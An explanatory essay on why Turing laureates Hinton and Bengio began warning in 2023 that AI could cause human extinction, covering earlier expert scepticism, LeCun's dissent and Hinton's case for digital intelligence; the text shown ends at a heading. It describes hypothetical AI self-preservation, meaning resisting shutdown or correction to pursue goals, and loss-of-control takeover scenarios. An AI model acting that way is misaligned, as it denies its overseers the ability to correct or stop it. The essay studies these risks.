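# The Turing Award winners who turned to AI risk warnings in 2023, and what their change of mind shows

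## The laureates, the extinction claim and the events of spring 2023

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, began to warn publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction. The third, Yann LeCun, rejected the warning in June 2023 and still rejects it. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction mistaken and "extremely destructive".

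The argument behind the warning was decades old by then. Most of the people who had made it were philosophers, mathematicians or independent writers, and few leading AI researchers had treated it as urgent.

### The award and the three careers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, gives the Turing Award each year. People often call it the Nobel Prize of computing, and it comes with $1 million, which Google helps to fund. It is named after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the mathematical foundations and limits of computing. In March 2019, ACM announced that the three men would share the 2018 award for making deep neural networks a central part of computing (ACM, 2019).

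Deep learning is a way of getting a computer to do a task without programming each step. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A learning algorithm changes the weights until the network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into the right output, such as the label "cat". Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the measure of success, but they don't write the resulting behaviour line by line.

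When Hinton began his graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, neural networks were in disrepute. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a 1969 book on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, that left many readers believing such devices were nonsense. Colleagues thought him "completely crazy", he recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. In 1983, he and Terrence Sejnowski invented the Boltzmann machine, one of the first networks able to form its own internal representations of data. Three years later he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed what backpropagation could do. This algorithm calculates the error at a network's output and passes it back through the layers, so that each weight can change to reduce it. Most neural networks still learn this way. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet,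 a contest in recognising objects in photographs, and researchers in the field came to accept neural networks. Hinton spent the following decade at Google, and in 2024, as the University of Toronto notes, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

LeCun sought Hinton out after reading his papers and did postdoctoral work under him. LeCun's main contribution is the convolutional neural network, which applies the same feature detectors across every part of an image and so needs far less computation. In the late 1980s he was the first to train one on images of handwritten digits. He went on to Bell Labs, New York University and then Facebook (now Meta), where he was chief AI scientist in 2023. He has since left the company.

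Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. In a 2000 paper he introduced word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as a pattern of activity across many units. His group later devised a form of attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. The language models behind today's chatbots depend on both. He and Ian Goodfellow also developed generative adversarial networks, which produce original images. He stayed in academia as a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of the research institute Mila, though in 2019 he was also advising Microsoft.

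The three have similar technical standing. They had also all been in a small minority with a view of neural networks that turned out to be right. Critics had theoretical reasons to expect training to get stuck in bad solutions, and LeCun recalled that people changed their minds because of experimental results, not theorems.

### The extinction-risk claim

The extinction-risk claim is the claim that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control. Loss of control means a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The argument for it runs as follows:

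1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The usual word for such a system is superintelligence.
2. The goals of these systems may differ from ours.
3. Some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, help with almost any other goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would tend to resist correction.
4. We may be unable to stop it.

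In this argument, a system has a goal if its behaviour steers towards some outcome across a range of circumstances, whether or not it wants or feels anything.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio supports the first step with two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a human would soon surpass humans, because it could copy itself onto many other computers, pool what the copies had learned, and read more than any person could in a lifetime. He argues that anyone who rejects the first hypothesis must suppose either that human intelligence has something supernatural in it or that intelligence is more than computation. He grants that evolution has given brains some learning tricks that current AI systems lack.

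The second step doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Bengio imagines people asking an AI system to fix climate change. In his example, the system produces a virus that kills much of humanity, because humans are the main obstacle to the fix and the instructions were unclear about what counted as harm. Companies are a more familiar case. Society wants useful goods and services from them but gives them a target that is easier to measure, profit within the law, and some then pollute and pay the fine, or lobby for a more convenient law. The gap between what people want and what they manage to specify is the core of what researchers call the alignment problem.

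The third step follows mostly from logic. More computing power helps with nearly every task, and a system can't complete any task while it is switched off. A system that can plan and can model the people in charge of it could therefore act as though it had a survival instinct, even if no one built one in.

The philosopher Karina Vold explained the fourth to Mannie (2023) with what she called the gorilla problem. Humans are only a little cleverer than gorillas, but that margin is enough to let them decide whether gorillas live or die. Gorillas survive because this happens to suit human values.

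In a shorter route to catastrophe, which Bengio considers the simplest to understand, a person sets out to destroy humanity and gives a powerful AI system that goal. This route requires only the first and last of the four steps.

Every step contains a "may" or a "tend to", and the obvious objection is that the harm might not happen, because engineers may learn to build systems whose goals reliably match ours. Bengio accepts this, but replies that nobody yet knows how to do it, and that a slight mismatch does more damage the more powerful the system is relative to the people around it. Neither argument gives a probability, and much of the later disagreement is about how large the risk is. Someone who gave each of the four steps an even chance, assuming the ones before it, would put the risk at about 6%. With a one in ten chance for each step, the risk would be one in 10,000, which many people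 would call negligible. People can also take the claim seriously and still expect a good outcome. Vold thought it "much more likely that everything's going to be fine", but still signed the public statement on extinction risk that appeared in May 2023.

Four earlier proponents come up often in this debate. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the early 2000s that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so designers have to work out in advance how to give a machine good ones. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the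 best-known book-length version of the argument, *Superintelligence* (2014), which also argues that very different final goals call for the same intermediate goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the mistake is giving machines fixed objectives, since even a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not then fetch the coffee.

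### From ChatGPT to LeCun's reply

The events that matter fall within seven months.

- 30 November 2022: The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and requests in conversation. OpenAI (2022) offered it free of charge as a research preview. According to an account that Willison (2023) reproduced, some employees had bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000; OpenAI's president put the actual figure at a million within five days.
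- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. The company claimed top-level scores on standardised tests, among them the bar exam for lawyers, though Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, noted that some of the old limitations remained.
- 22 March 2023: This is the date on Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Press coverage began on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, Elon Musk among them. Bengio signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and so did Russell.
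- 1 May 2023: Hinton made his departure from Google public in an interview with the New York Times. He had given notice in April, as Metz (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, reported, and he had not signed the March letter.
- 22 May 2023: Bengio published his essay on rogue AI.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio both signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had done so.
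- 13 June 2023: At a Meta press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea that humans might stumble into building a superintelligence that escapes their control "just preposterous", as Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported. By 15 June the phrase in Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, was "preposterously ridiculous".

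The extinction statement came out exactly six months after ChatGPT. The dates alone cannot establish that chatbots changed the two men's minds, so the evidence has to come from what each man said about his reasons.

The March letter and the May statement differed in substance, though many people signed both. Signatories of the letter asked for a halt of at least six months, while those who signed the statement agreed only on how seriously to take the risk, which a person could do while opposing any pause. Bengio signed both, and Hinton signed only the statement. Hinton did not resign from Google in protest. He said that the company had "acted very responsibly", and that he wanted to talk about safety without having to consider the effect on its business, according to Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023).

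### Insiders, outsiders and two questions

According to the opening of the same Associated Press report, Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former statesman Henry Kissinger had all warned about AI, but the worries of "insiders in the AI research community" were attracting particular attention. Here, an insider is someone with recognised contributions to machine-learning research, such as Hinton or Bengio, and an outsider is someone who argues about AI risk without them, such as a philosopher, a forecaster or an independent writer.

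Whether someone is an insider depends on their research record, not on whether they work for an AI company. Hinton remained an insider after he left Google in the spring of 2023, while a manager at a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) may have no research record.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are outsiders by this definition. Russell is an insider, and he had been warning about the danger for years before Hinton and Bengio did, so concern about it was never confined to outsiders. Good, a statistician, is harder to classify. He had no part in building modern AI, but a method he published in the 1950s later became widely used in language modelling.

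In 2023 Hinton and Bengio publicly reversed their positions on the extinction-risk claim, which neither had earlier treated as pressing. Before then, leading AI researchers had dismissed, postponed or neglected the claim. What the reversals show about this earlier scepticism depends on what it rested on. If the sceptics had a reply to the argument for the claim and later found a flaw in that reply, the argument has become stronger. If they had merely assumed that superintelligence was remote and then came to think it was near, the argument is as strong as before and only the expected date has changed. If they had never examined the argument carefully, their lack of concern was always poor evidence against it.

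The reversals may not end the division between those who build AI and those who had warned about it from outside. Hinton and Bengio, who were the two most cited computer scientists in the world by the Center for AI Safety's count, now accept a conclusion that outsiders had argued for over many years. But LeCun, who shared the prize and much of his working life with them, does not accept it. Even where insiders and outsiders agree that the risk is real, they may have different reasons for thinking so and want different things done about it.

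## What leading AI researchers said about the danger before 2023

Before 2023, leading AI researchers who gave little weight to the claim that AI could cause human extinction had different reasons. Some thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about. Some thought intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate anyone. Others objected that talk of the danger would hurt the field and distract people from more immediate harms. Some seem to have had no considered view. Bengio and LeCun each held more than one of these positions. Other insiders took the danger seriously, going back to Turing in 1951.

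### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of prominent colleagues to consider where their work might lead. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. They include Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both became well-known sceptics, but none of the three laureates.

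After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the two situations very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on research, soon after learning how to modify genetic material. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that AI researchers, by contrast, openly called their field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

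One of the panel's three groups examined popular fears about AI. Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about humans losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group suggested that researchers tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turn attention to shorter-term problems. It also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

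Horvitz and Selman referred to a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort", but they didn't give one in their interim report. The closest they came was mentioning the slow pace of progress. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

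The panel was not unanimous either. David McAllester, a Chicago computer scientist, chaired its group on long-term control, according to Scott Alexander's 2015 Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. McAllester thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves one day, and he called the prospect "incredibly dangerous".

### Human-level AI as a distant prospect

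Ng made the best-known analogy for this position. He had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Early in 2015, he compared trying to stop AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", as Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reported. He said overpopulation might become a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on it productively now.

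Ng based his expectation of a long delay on machine translation. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had by then processed almost all the available text that existed in both languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

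The comparison with Mars also assumes that people will have time to act once the problem becomes visible. A colony would fill up gradually, and its inhabitants would notice. But an AI system might go from human-level ability to far beyond it in a short time, and people would need to have done the preparatory work already. Alexander thought the dispute over how soon to act depended mostly on this possibility, and he saw little sign that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject had understood it.

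Ng, who had been on a committee on the subject in 2009, repeated the line in March 2016. He said he didn't object to other people forming such committees, "but I don't want to be on it", according to Fortune (2016).

LeCun also thought the prospect was remote. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from March 2015, he described human-level AI as a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, which made superintelligence irrelevant for the foreseeable future. In a statement that Alexander reproduced that May, LeCun called an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but added that "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". His model was the bioethics panels that existed before genetic engineering was widely used.

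Hinton's case is the most striking of the three, because he thought AI was decades away but was pessimistic about almost everything else. In 2015 he gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London where Bostrom also spoke. Khatchadourian (2015) recorded their conversation afterwards in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless", explaining that political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

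Those remarks were about misuse by governments. Khatchadourian then asked whether humans could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biology, but there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". Hinton therefore already doubted, eight years before he left Google, that people could control a more intelligent machine. But he thought such a machine was at least 55 years away, so he did not present this as an urgent warning.

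### Machines without a drive to dominate

LeCun also had an objection that did not depend on when superintelligence might arrive. According to the subtitle of LeCun (2019), *Don't Fear the Terminator*, AI "never needed to evolve, so it didn't develop the survival instinct" that leads creatures to dominate one another. On this view, people who expect a clever machine to seek power are projecting onto it a trait that animals evolved because they had to compete to survive and reproduce.

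This objection targets the part of the extinction argument about instrumental goals, and the standard reply had already been published. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argued that pursuing a task can lead a system to avoid shutdown and gather resources, so neither tendency has to come from evolution.

The three still wanted research on when seeking resources would really be a system's best strategy, and they thought it might be possible to design systems that don't resist shutdown. LeCun's point about evolution is a good answer to the fear that a machine will enjoy power, but by itself it doesn't address a machine that resists shutdown only so that it can finish a job.

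### Damage to the field and more immediate harms

Some researchers worried that the warnings themselves could harm the field. In a 2013 post that Alexander's article also quotes, LeCun wrote that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". When the field failed to meet grand expectations, funders cut research budgets. Predictions of catastrophe could lead to similar cuts, because they also made AI sound much more powerful than it was.

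Bengio was blunter. He told Popular Science in 2015 that people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He said it could confuse the public and put off investors and students. He also feared that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger "might take people like us as targets".

A related complaint was that worrying about extinction drew attention away from nearer problems. Ng said in 2015 that the worst case for AI was mass unemployment, not killer robots (InformationWeek, *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work*, 2015). In January 2016 Bengio told Knight (*Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, 2016) that he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses than about computers taking over. Khatchadourian found that many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction, partly because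 AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door.

These arguments were about what researchers should say in public and work on, and they don't bear on whether the extinction-risk claim is true. A warning can be correct even if it causes a field to lose funding, and mass unemployment doesn't make loss of control less likely. The arguments are persuasive mainly to people who already think extinction risk is small or remote.

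### No considered view

People rarely say that they haven't thought about something, so the evidence for this position is indirect. Some of it comes from Bengio's 2016 interview, in which Knight asked about the idea that an AI could start improving itself and become hard to control. "It's not how AI is built these days", Bengio answered, explaining that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in very specialised ways. This accurately described the systems of 2016, but the worry was about later ones.

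Knight then asked whether Bengio had ever expected to have to tell people that AI wasn't about to take over the world. Bengio called it "certainly a new concern". He said AI had been a disappointment for years, and the machines were "still so stupid" that he used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name. But Good had published his argument about an intelligence explosion half a century earlier, so the concern was new only to people who had been busy getting neural networks to work at all. This suggests that Bengio had had little occasion to examine the argument, rather than that he had weighed and rejected it. He did agree that people should discuss the eventual consequences.

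Other dismissals were aimed at the idea that machines would wake up or become conscious. In May 2015 Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic (quoted in Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). Ng told Splinter that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to sentience or consciousness. Both may well have been right, but Bostrom and Russell's argument doesn't require a machine to wake up or feel anything.

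### The open letter that all three laureates signed

In January 2015 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hosted a private meeting in Puerto Rico of AI researchers, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter that came out of the meeting. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all signed it, and their names are listed consecutively near the top of the signatories in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the version that AI Magazine printed. Horvitz, Selman, Etzioni, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk also signed.

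Many people with different opinions could sign the letter because its requests were modest. It recommends "expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories agreed that this research was important and timely and could begin immediately. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls", but it does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it does not call for a slowdown. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called it "remarkably even-handed" and criticized other outlets for reporting it as an alarm.

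The research agenda attached to the letter, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote, went further. One section covers systems that surpass humans at most cognitive tasks, and discusses shutdown and loss of control. Russell and colleagues argued that the probability of building these systems "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in such research, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. But the letter offered the agenda as a set of examples, so signatories didn't have to agree with every item, and someone who expected superintelligence in 300 years could have signed in good conscience. The three signatures show that the laureates thought safety research respectable in 2015, but not that any of them considered extinction a real possibility.

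### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle what experts believed by surveying them. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has recognized for long records of significant work. The survey used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, or 41%.

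| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5% of the fellows who replied answered either more than 25 years or "never".

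In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell objected that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell was one of the fellows surveyed and had answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe pointed out that Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date, and that Bostrom himself suspected experts' typical estimates gave too little weight to late arrival dates. They added that nobody would ignore a climate catastrophe just because it was more than 25 years away. They also noted that Bostrom had asked leading researchers about harm, and that more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

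They were right about the central point, though some of their counter-evidence was imprecise. An outcome that is bad "on balance" may be far from extinction. They also suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have written a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, but his question had no option for fellows who thought it possible but unlikely. The poll does show that only six of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence by about 2041. This is good evidence that the fellows thought it was distant, but it doesn't show how dangerous they thought it would be.

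In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an unnamed fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed the agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data, but did not address the objection that his question had left out danger. He was less dismissive than the headline in an article in the online magazine Inverse, where he accepted that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more.

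### The insiders who were already worried

In 1951, before there was a field of AI, Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Dafoe and Russell noted that Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), had described in 1960 what researchers now call the alignment problem. They also counted Good and Marvin Minsky, Hinton's old adversary on neural networks, among those who had pointed to the risks.

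Among researchers active in 2015, Shane Legg had gone furthest in combining building AI with worrying about it. He ended his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Superintelligence*, by suggesting that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He then co-founded DeepMind to build general AI, and Google bought the company in 2014. In an interview he predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s and that the risks would start to matter in practice after that.

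Russell had begun asking his colleagues for their views, and he reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were privately coming to think the issue was very serious. If he was right, published remarks from these years make the field look calmer than it was, though nobody can check private conversations.

The statements from Turing, Legg and Russell appear in Alexander's post on Slate Star Codex. He wrote it in May 2015 in response to a series of articles that quoted Ng, LeCun and a few others and concluded that real AI researchers weren't worried. His list has twelve names, including Turing, Good, McAllester and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Sutton had warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

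Not all twelve people on Alexander's list feared extinction. He included anyone eminent who had made strong statements about extreme risk or about a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, looked forward to robots replacing humanity as its heirs. Because Alexander went looking for people with such views, his list doesn't show how common they were, but it does refute the claim that no serious researcher held them.

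Alexander also argued that the two camps hardly disagreed. Both thought that human-level AI was a long way off, that research shouldn't be banned, and that a few bright people should start on the problem. In his view they differed over when to begin preparing. LeCun's remark about precautionary measures and Horvitz's comment in a radio interview that even a small chance of such outcomes justified some effort both fit this account. But it doesn't fit everyone, since Legg expected human-level AI within about a decade, while Ng spoke of hundreds of years. That gap alone may explain why Legg and his co-founders made an AI ethics board a condition of joining Google, while Ng didn't want to sit on a committee.

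## Why Hinton changed his mind

For 49 of his 50 years of work on neural networks, Hinton believed that brains were better at learning than anything he or his colleagues could build. By the spring of 2023 he no longer believed this. "I'd always kind of ignored the existential threat before", he told Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview. He now saw "a significant chance" that AI would wipe out humanity.

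Hinton's case rests on two arguments. The first is that digital systems may be a better form of intelligence than brains, so they could overtake people soon. The second is that a system cleverer than people would probably seek power over them, because power helps with almost any task. Someone could accept the first argument and still expect superintelligent machines to be harmless.

### Mortal and immortal computers

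Hinton's view changed while he was trying to make computers more like brains. He told a panel in October 2023 that he had "an epiphany" that spring while thinking about analog computation and energy use, according to a transcript from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023).

A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware. The same program gives the same result on any suitable machine, so it survives when one machine breaks. This requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. An analog computer could use much less energy. It might represent a unit's activity as a voltage and a weight as an electrical conductance, so that the current through the component is the product of the two. A digital chip needs many switching operations to do the same multiplication. The brain, which by Hinton's figure runs on about 30 watts, is closer to the analog design.

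But no two analog devices are quite alike. A network that learns on one comes to depend on the quirks of its components, so its weights won't work properly on another. When the device breaks, the knowledge is lost. Hinton named this "mortal computation". According to *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which builds on his idea, engineers who accept it could save a great deal of energy but could no longer copy a program to millions of machines.

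Backpropagation doesn't suit such a device, because it needs an accurate description of the computation to work out how each weight contributed to the error. In late 2022 Hinton proposed a substitute, the forward-forward algorithm. Each layer has its own score, the sum of the squares of its units' activities. The layer adjusts its weights to raise the score on positive data (real examples) and lower it on negative data (false examples). No error signal travels back through the network. Hinton also thought backpropagation implausible as an account of how the brain learns. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains that he saw no convincing evidence that the cortex sends errors backwards or stores the activity that backpropagation would need.

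Hinton had expected work on mortal computers to improve AI by making it more like the brain. Instead, thinking about them drew his attention to something digital computers can do that brains can't.

### How identical copies share what they learn

He set out the argument in a public lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, "Two Paths to Intelligence". The abstract appears in Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). The sharing works like this:

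1. Engineers run many copies of one network, all with the same weights, on different machines.
2. Each copy processes different data, and the learning algorithm calculates how that copy's weights should change.
3. The machines average these changes and apply the average to every copy.
4. The copies are identical again, and each has gained from data that only one of them processed.

If N copies have weights w, and copy i calculates a change Δwᵢ, then every copy's new weights are w + (Δw₁ + … + Δw_N)/N. This averaging works only because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Different brains have different connections, so even if a surgeon could read out the strength of every connection in a physicist's brain, the list would be useless to a student.

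The student has to learn from what the physicist says and does. AI researchers use a similar method called distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. A mortal computer would have to pass on its knowledge this way before it broke, and Hinton calls the process slow and painful.

If a model has a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, one full exchange between copies involves 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A sentence carries about 100 bits, according to a listener's notes on one of Hinton's lectures, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*. The exchange is therefore equivalent to roughly 160 billion sentences, and a person who spoke one every five seconds without a break would need about 25,000 years to say them. In a podcast excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton gives a lower figure of around a trillion bits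 for a trillion connections, which would still take the speaker about 1,600 years.

These figures compare bandwidth, not how much is learned. Many of the bits in a weight change are redundant, while a few words can tell a listener a lot if she already knows the background. The averaging also happens during training. In 2023 a released chatbot's weights normally stayed fixed while people used it, so one copy did not learn from what a user had just told another. Hinton told the BBC that it was "as if you had 10,000 people" who all knew whatever any one of them had learned (Fortune, 2023). That comparison describes training well but is misleading about everyday use. The advantage is still large, since a model gets most of its knowledge in training.

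### More knowledge in fewer connections

Sharing helps explain how a model can take in so much data, but not how it stores what it learns. In a 60 Minutes exchange that Digital Scholarship reproduces, Hinton said the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet knew far more than any person. He inferred that they had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". The method they use is backpropagation, which he believes scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

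Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton said at a conference in early May 2023 that a chatbot knows a thousand times as much as a person. If it does so with a hundredth of the connections, it holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection.

That number is too rough to take seriously. Knowledge has no agreed unit, a connection in the brain may do more than a single weight, and people also need their connections to see and walk. A chatbot has processed far more text than anyone could read, so it would know more facts even if its learning rule were no better than the brain's. Hinton's comparison shows that a trillion weights can hold an enormous amount, but not that a brain would run out of room if its owner lived long enough to read the same material.

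At the MIT panel, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with much of what Hinton said but put more emphasis on the internet, which he compared to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. On this account, AI advanced quickly because people had spent decades writing down what they knew in a form machines could use. That would explain much of what impressed Hinton even if backpropagation were no better than the brain's way of learning. Hinton himself hedges his claim that it is better, usually with "probably" or "may".

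### The joke and the forecast

Hinton's forecast also changed because of what he saw AI systems do. For years he had told people it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny. Then Google's language model PaLM did it. "That shocked me", he told Lazarus. He also thought GPT-4 was starting to show common-sense reasoning. According to Metz, Hinton had thought language models handled language less well than people do, but his view began to shift in 2022, when Google and OpenAI built systems that learned from much larger amounts of text.

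One objection is that a model can explain a joke without understanding it, by reproducing patterns from similar explanations. Hinton replied in *AI may soon outsmart humans*, a PoliticsHome article for parliamentarians. A language model turns each fragment of text into a set of active features, then adjusts them according to the surrounding words. For example, the fragment "may" could be a month, a name or a verb. If "feb" appears nearby, the model strengthens the feature for time and weakens the one for living things. Hinton argues that a model can predict the next word really well only if it builds up the meaning of the whole sentence in this way, and that people probably do something similar. Neuroscientists have not established this claim about people, but the argument about danger does not depend on it, because a system that predicts and plans better than people could be dangerous whether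 or not it understands as they do.

Hinton had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years to become more intelligent than people, and in 2015 he had said it would happen no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 his tentative estimate was 5 to 20 years, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported, or between 2028 and 2043.

His estimate has stayed close to the 2023 range. In October 2026, Krone's *KI-Pionier*, an Austrian report on his lecture in Vienna, put superintelligence ten years away in its headline, close to the middle of that range. That June, he had told Fortune (2026) more specifically that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade.

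### Energy and data

Hinton agrees that digital systems use far more energy than the brain, which is an obvious objection to the idea that digital intelligence is better. He told the MIT panel that they were probably a better form of intelligence "that couldn't evolve because it's so energy-intensive", and that people had to create it. An animal has to find enough food to run its brain, while a company can build a power station. A system that uses more energy can still be more intelligent, but its energy use limits how many copies a company can afford to run, and so how quickly digital systems could take over human work.

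A second objection is that people learn from much less data. In 2015, Ng had used this gap to argue that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Hinton's answer is that critics were wrong to compare an MIT undergraduate, who has years of experience, with a neural network that starts from nothing. If a large language model and the undergraduate both face a new task, he said, the difference in how many examples they need is much smaller. Both start with what statisticians call a rich prior, earlier knowledge that lets them learn more from a few new examples.

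He is right that this comparison is fairer, but a model still gets its prior from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a person gets it from evolution and a childhood. If AI still needs huge amounts of human writing to reach human level, it might stall when the writing runs out. In 2026 Hinton told Fortune that it need not stall, because a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another one, and learn from the contradiction without new data. He concluded that language models could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data". A contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong but not which one, so the method should work best where a system can check each step. Mathematics is the clearest case, which fits his prediction about mathematicians. It is harder to see how a model could settle a question in medicine without new experiments.

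These replies make the early arrival of superior AI more plausible than it looked in 2015, but they don't establish when it would arrive or address what it would do.

### Why a more intelligent system might seek control

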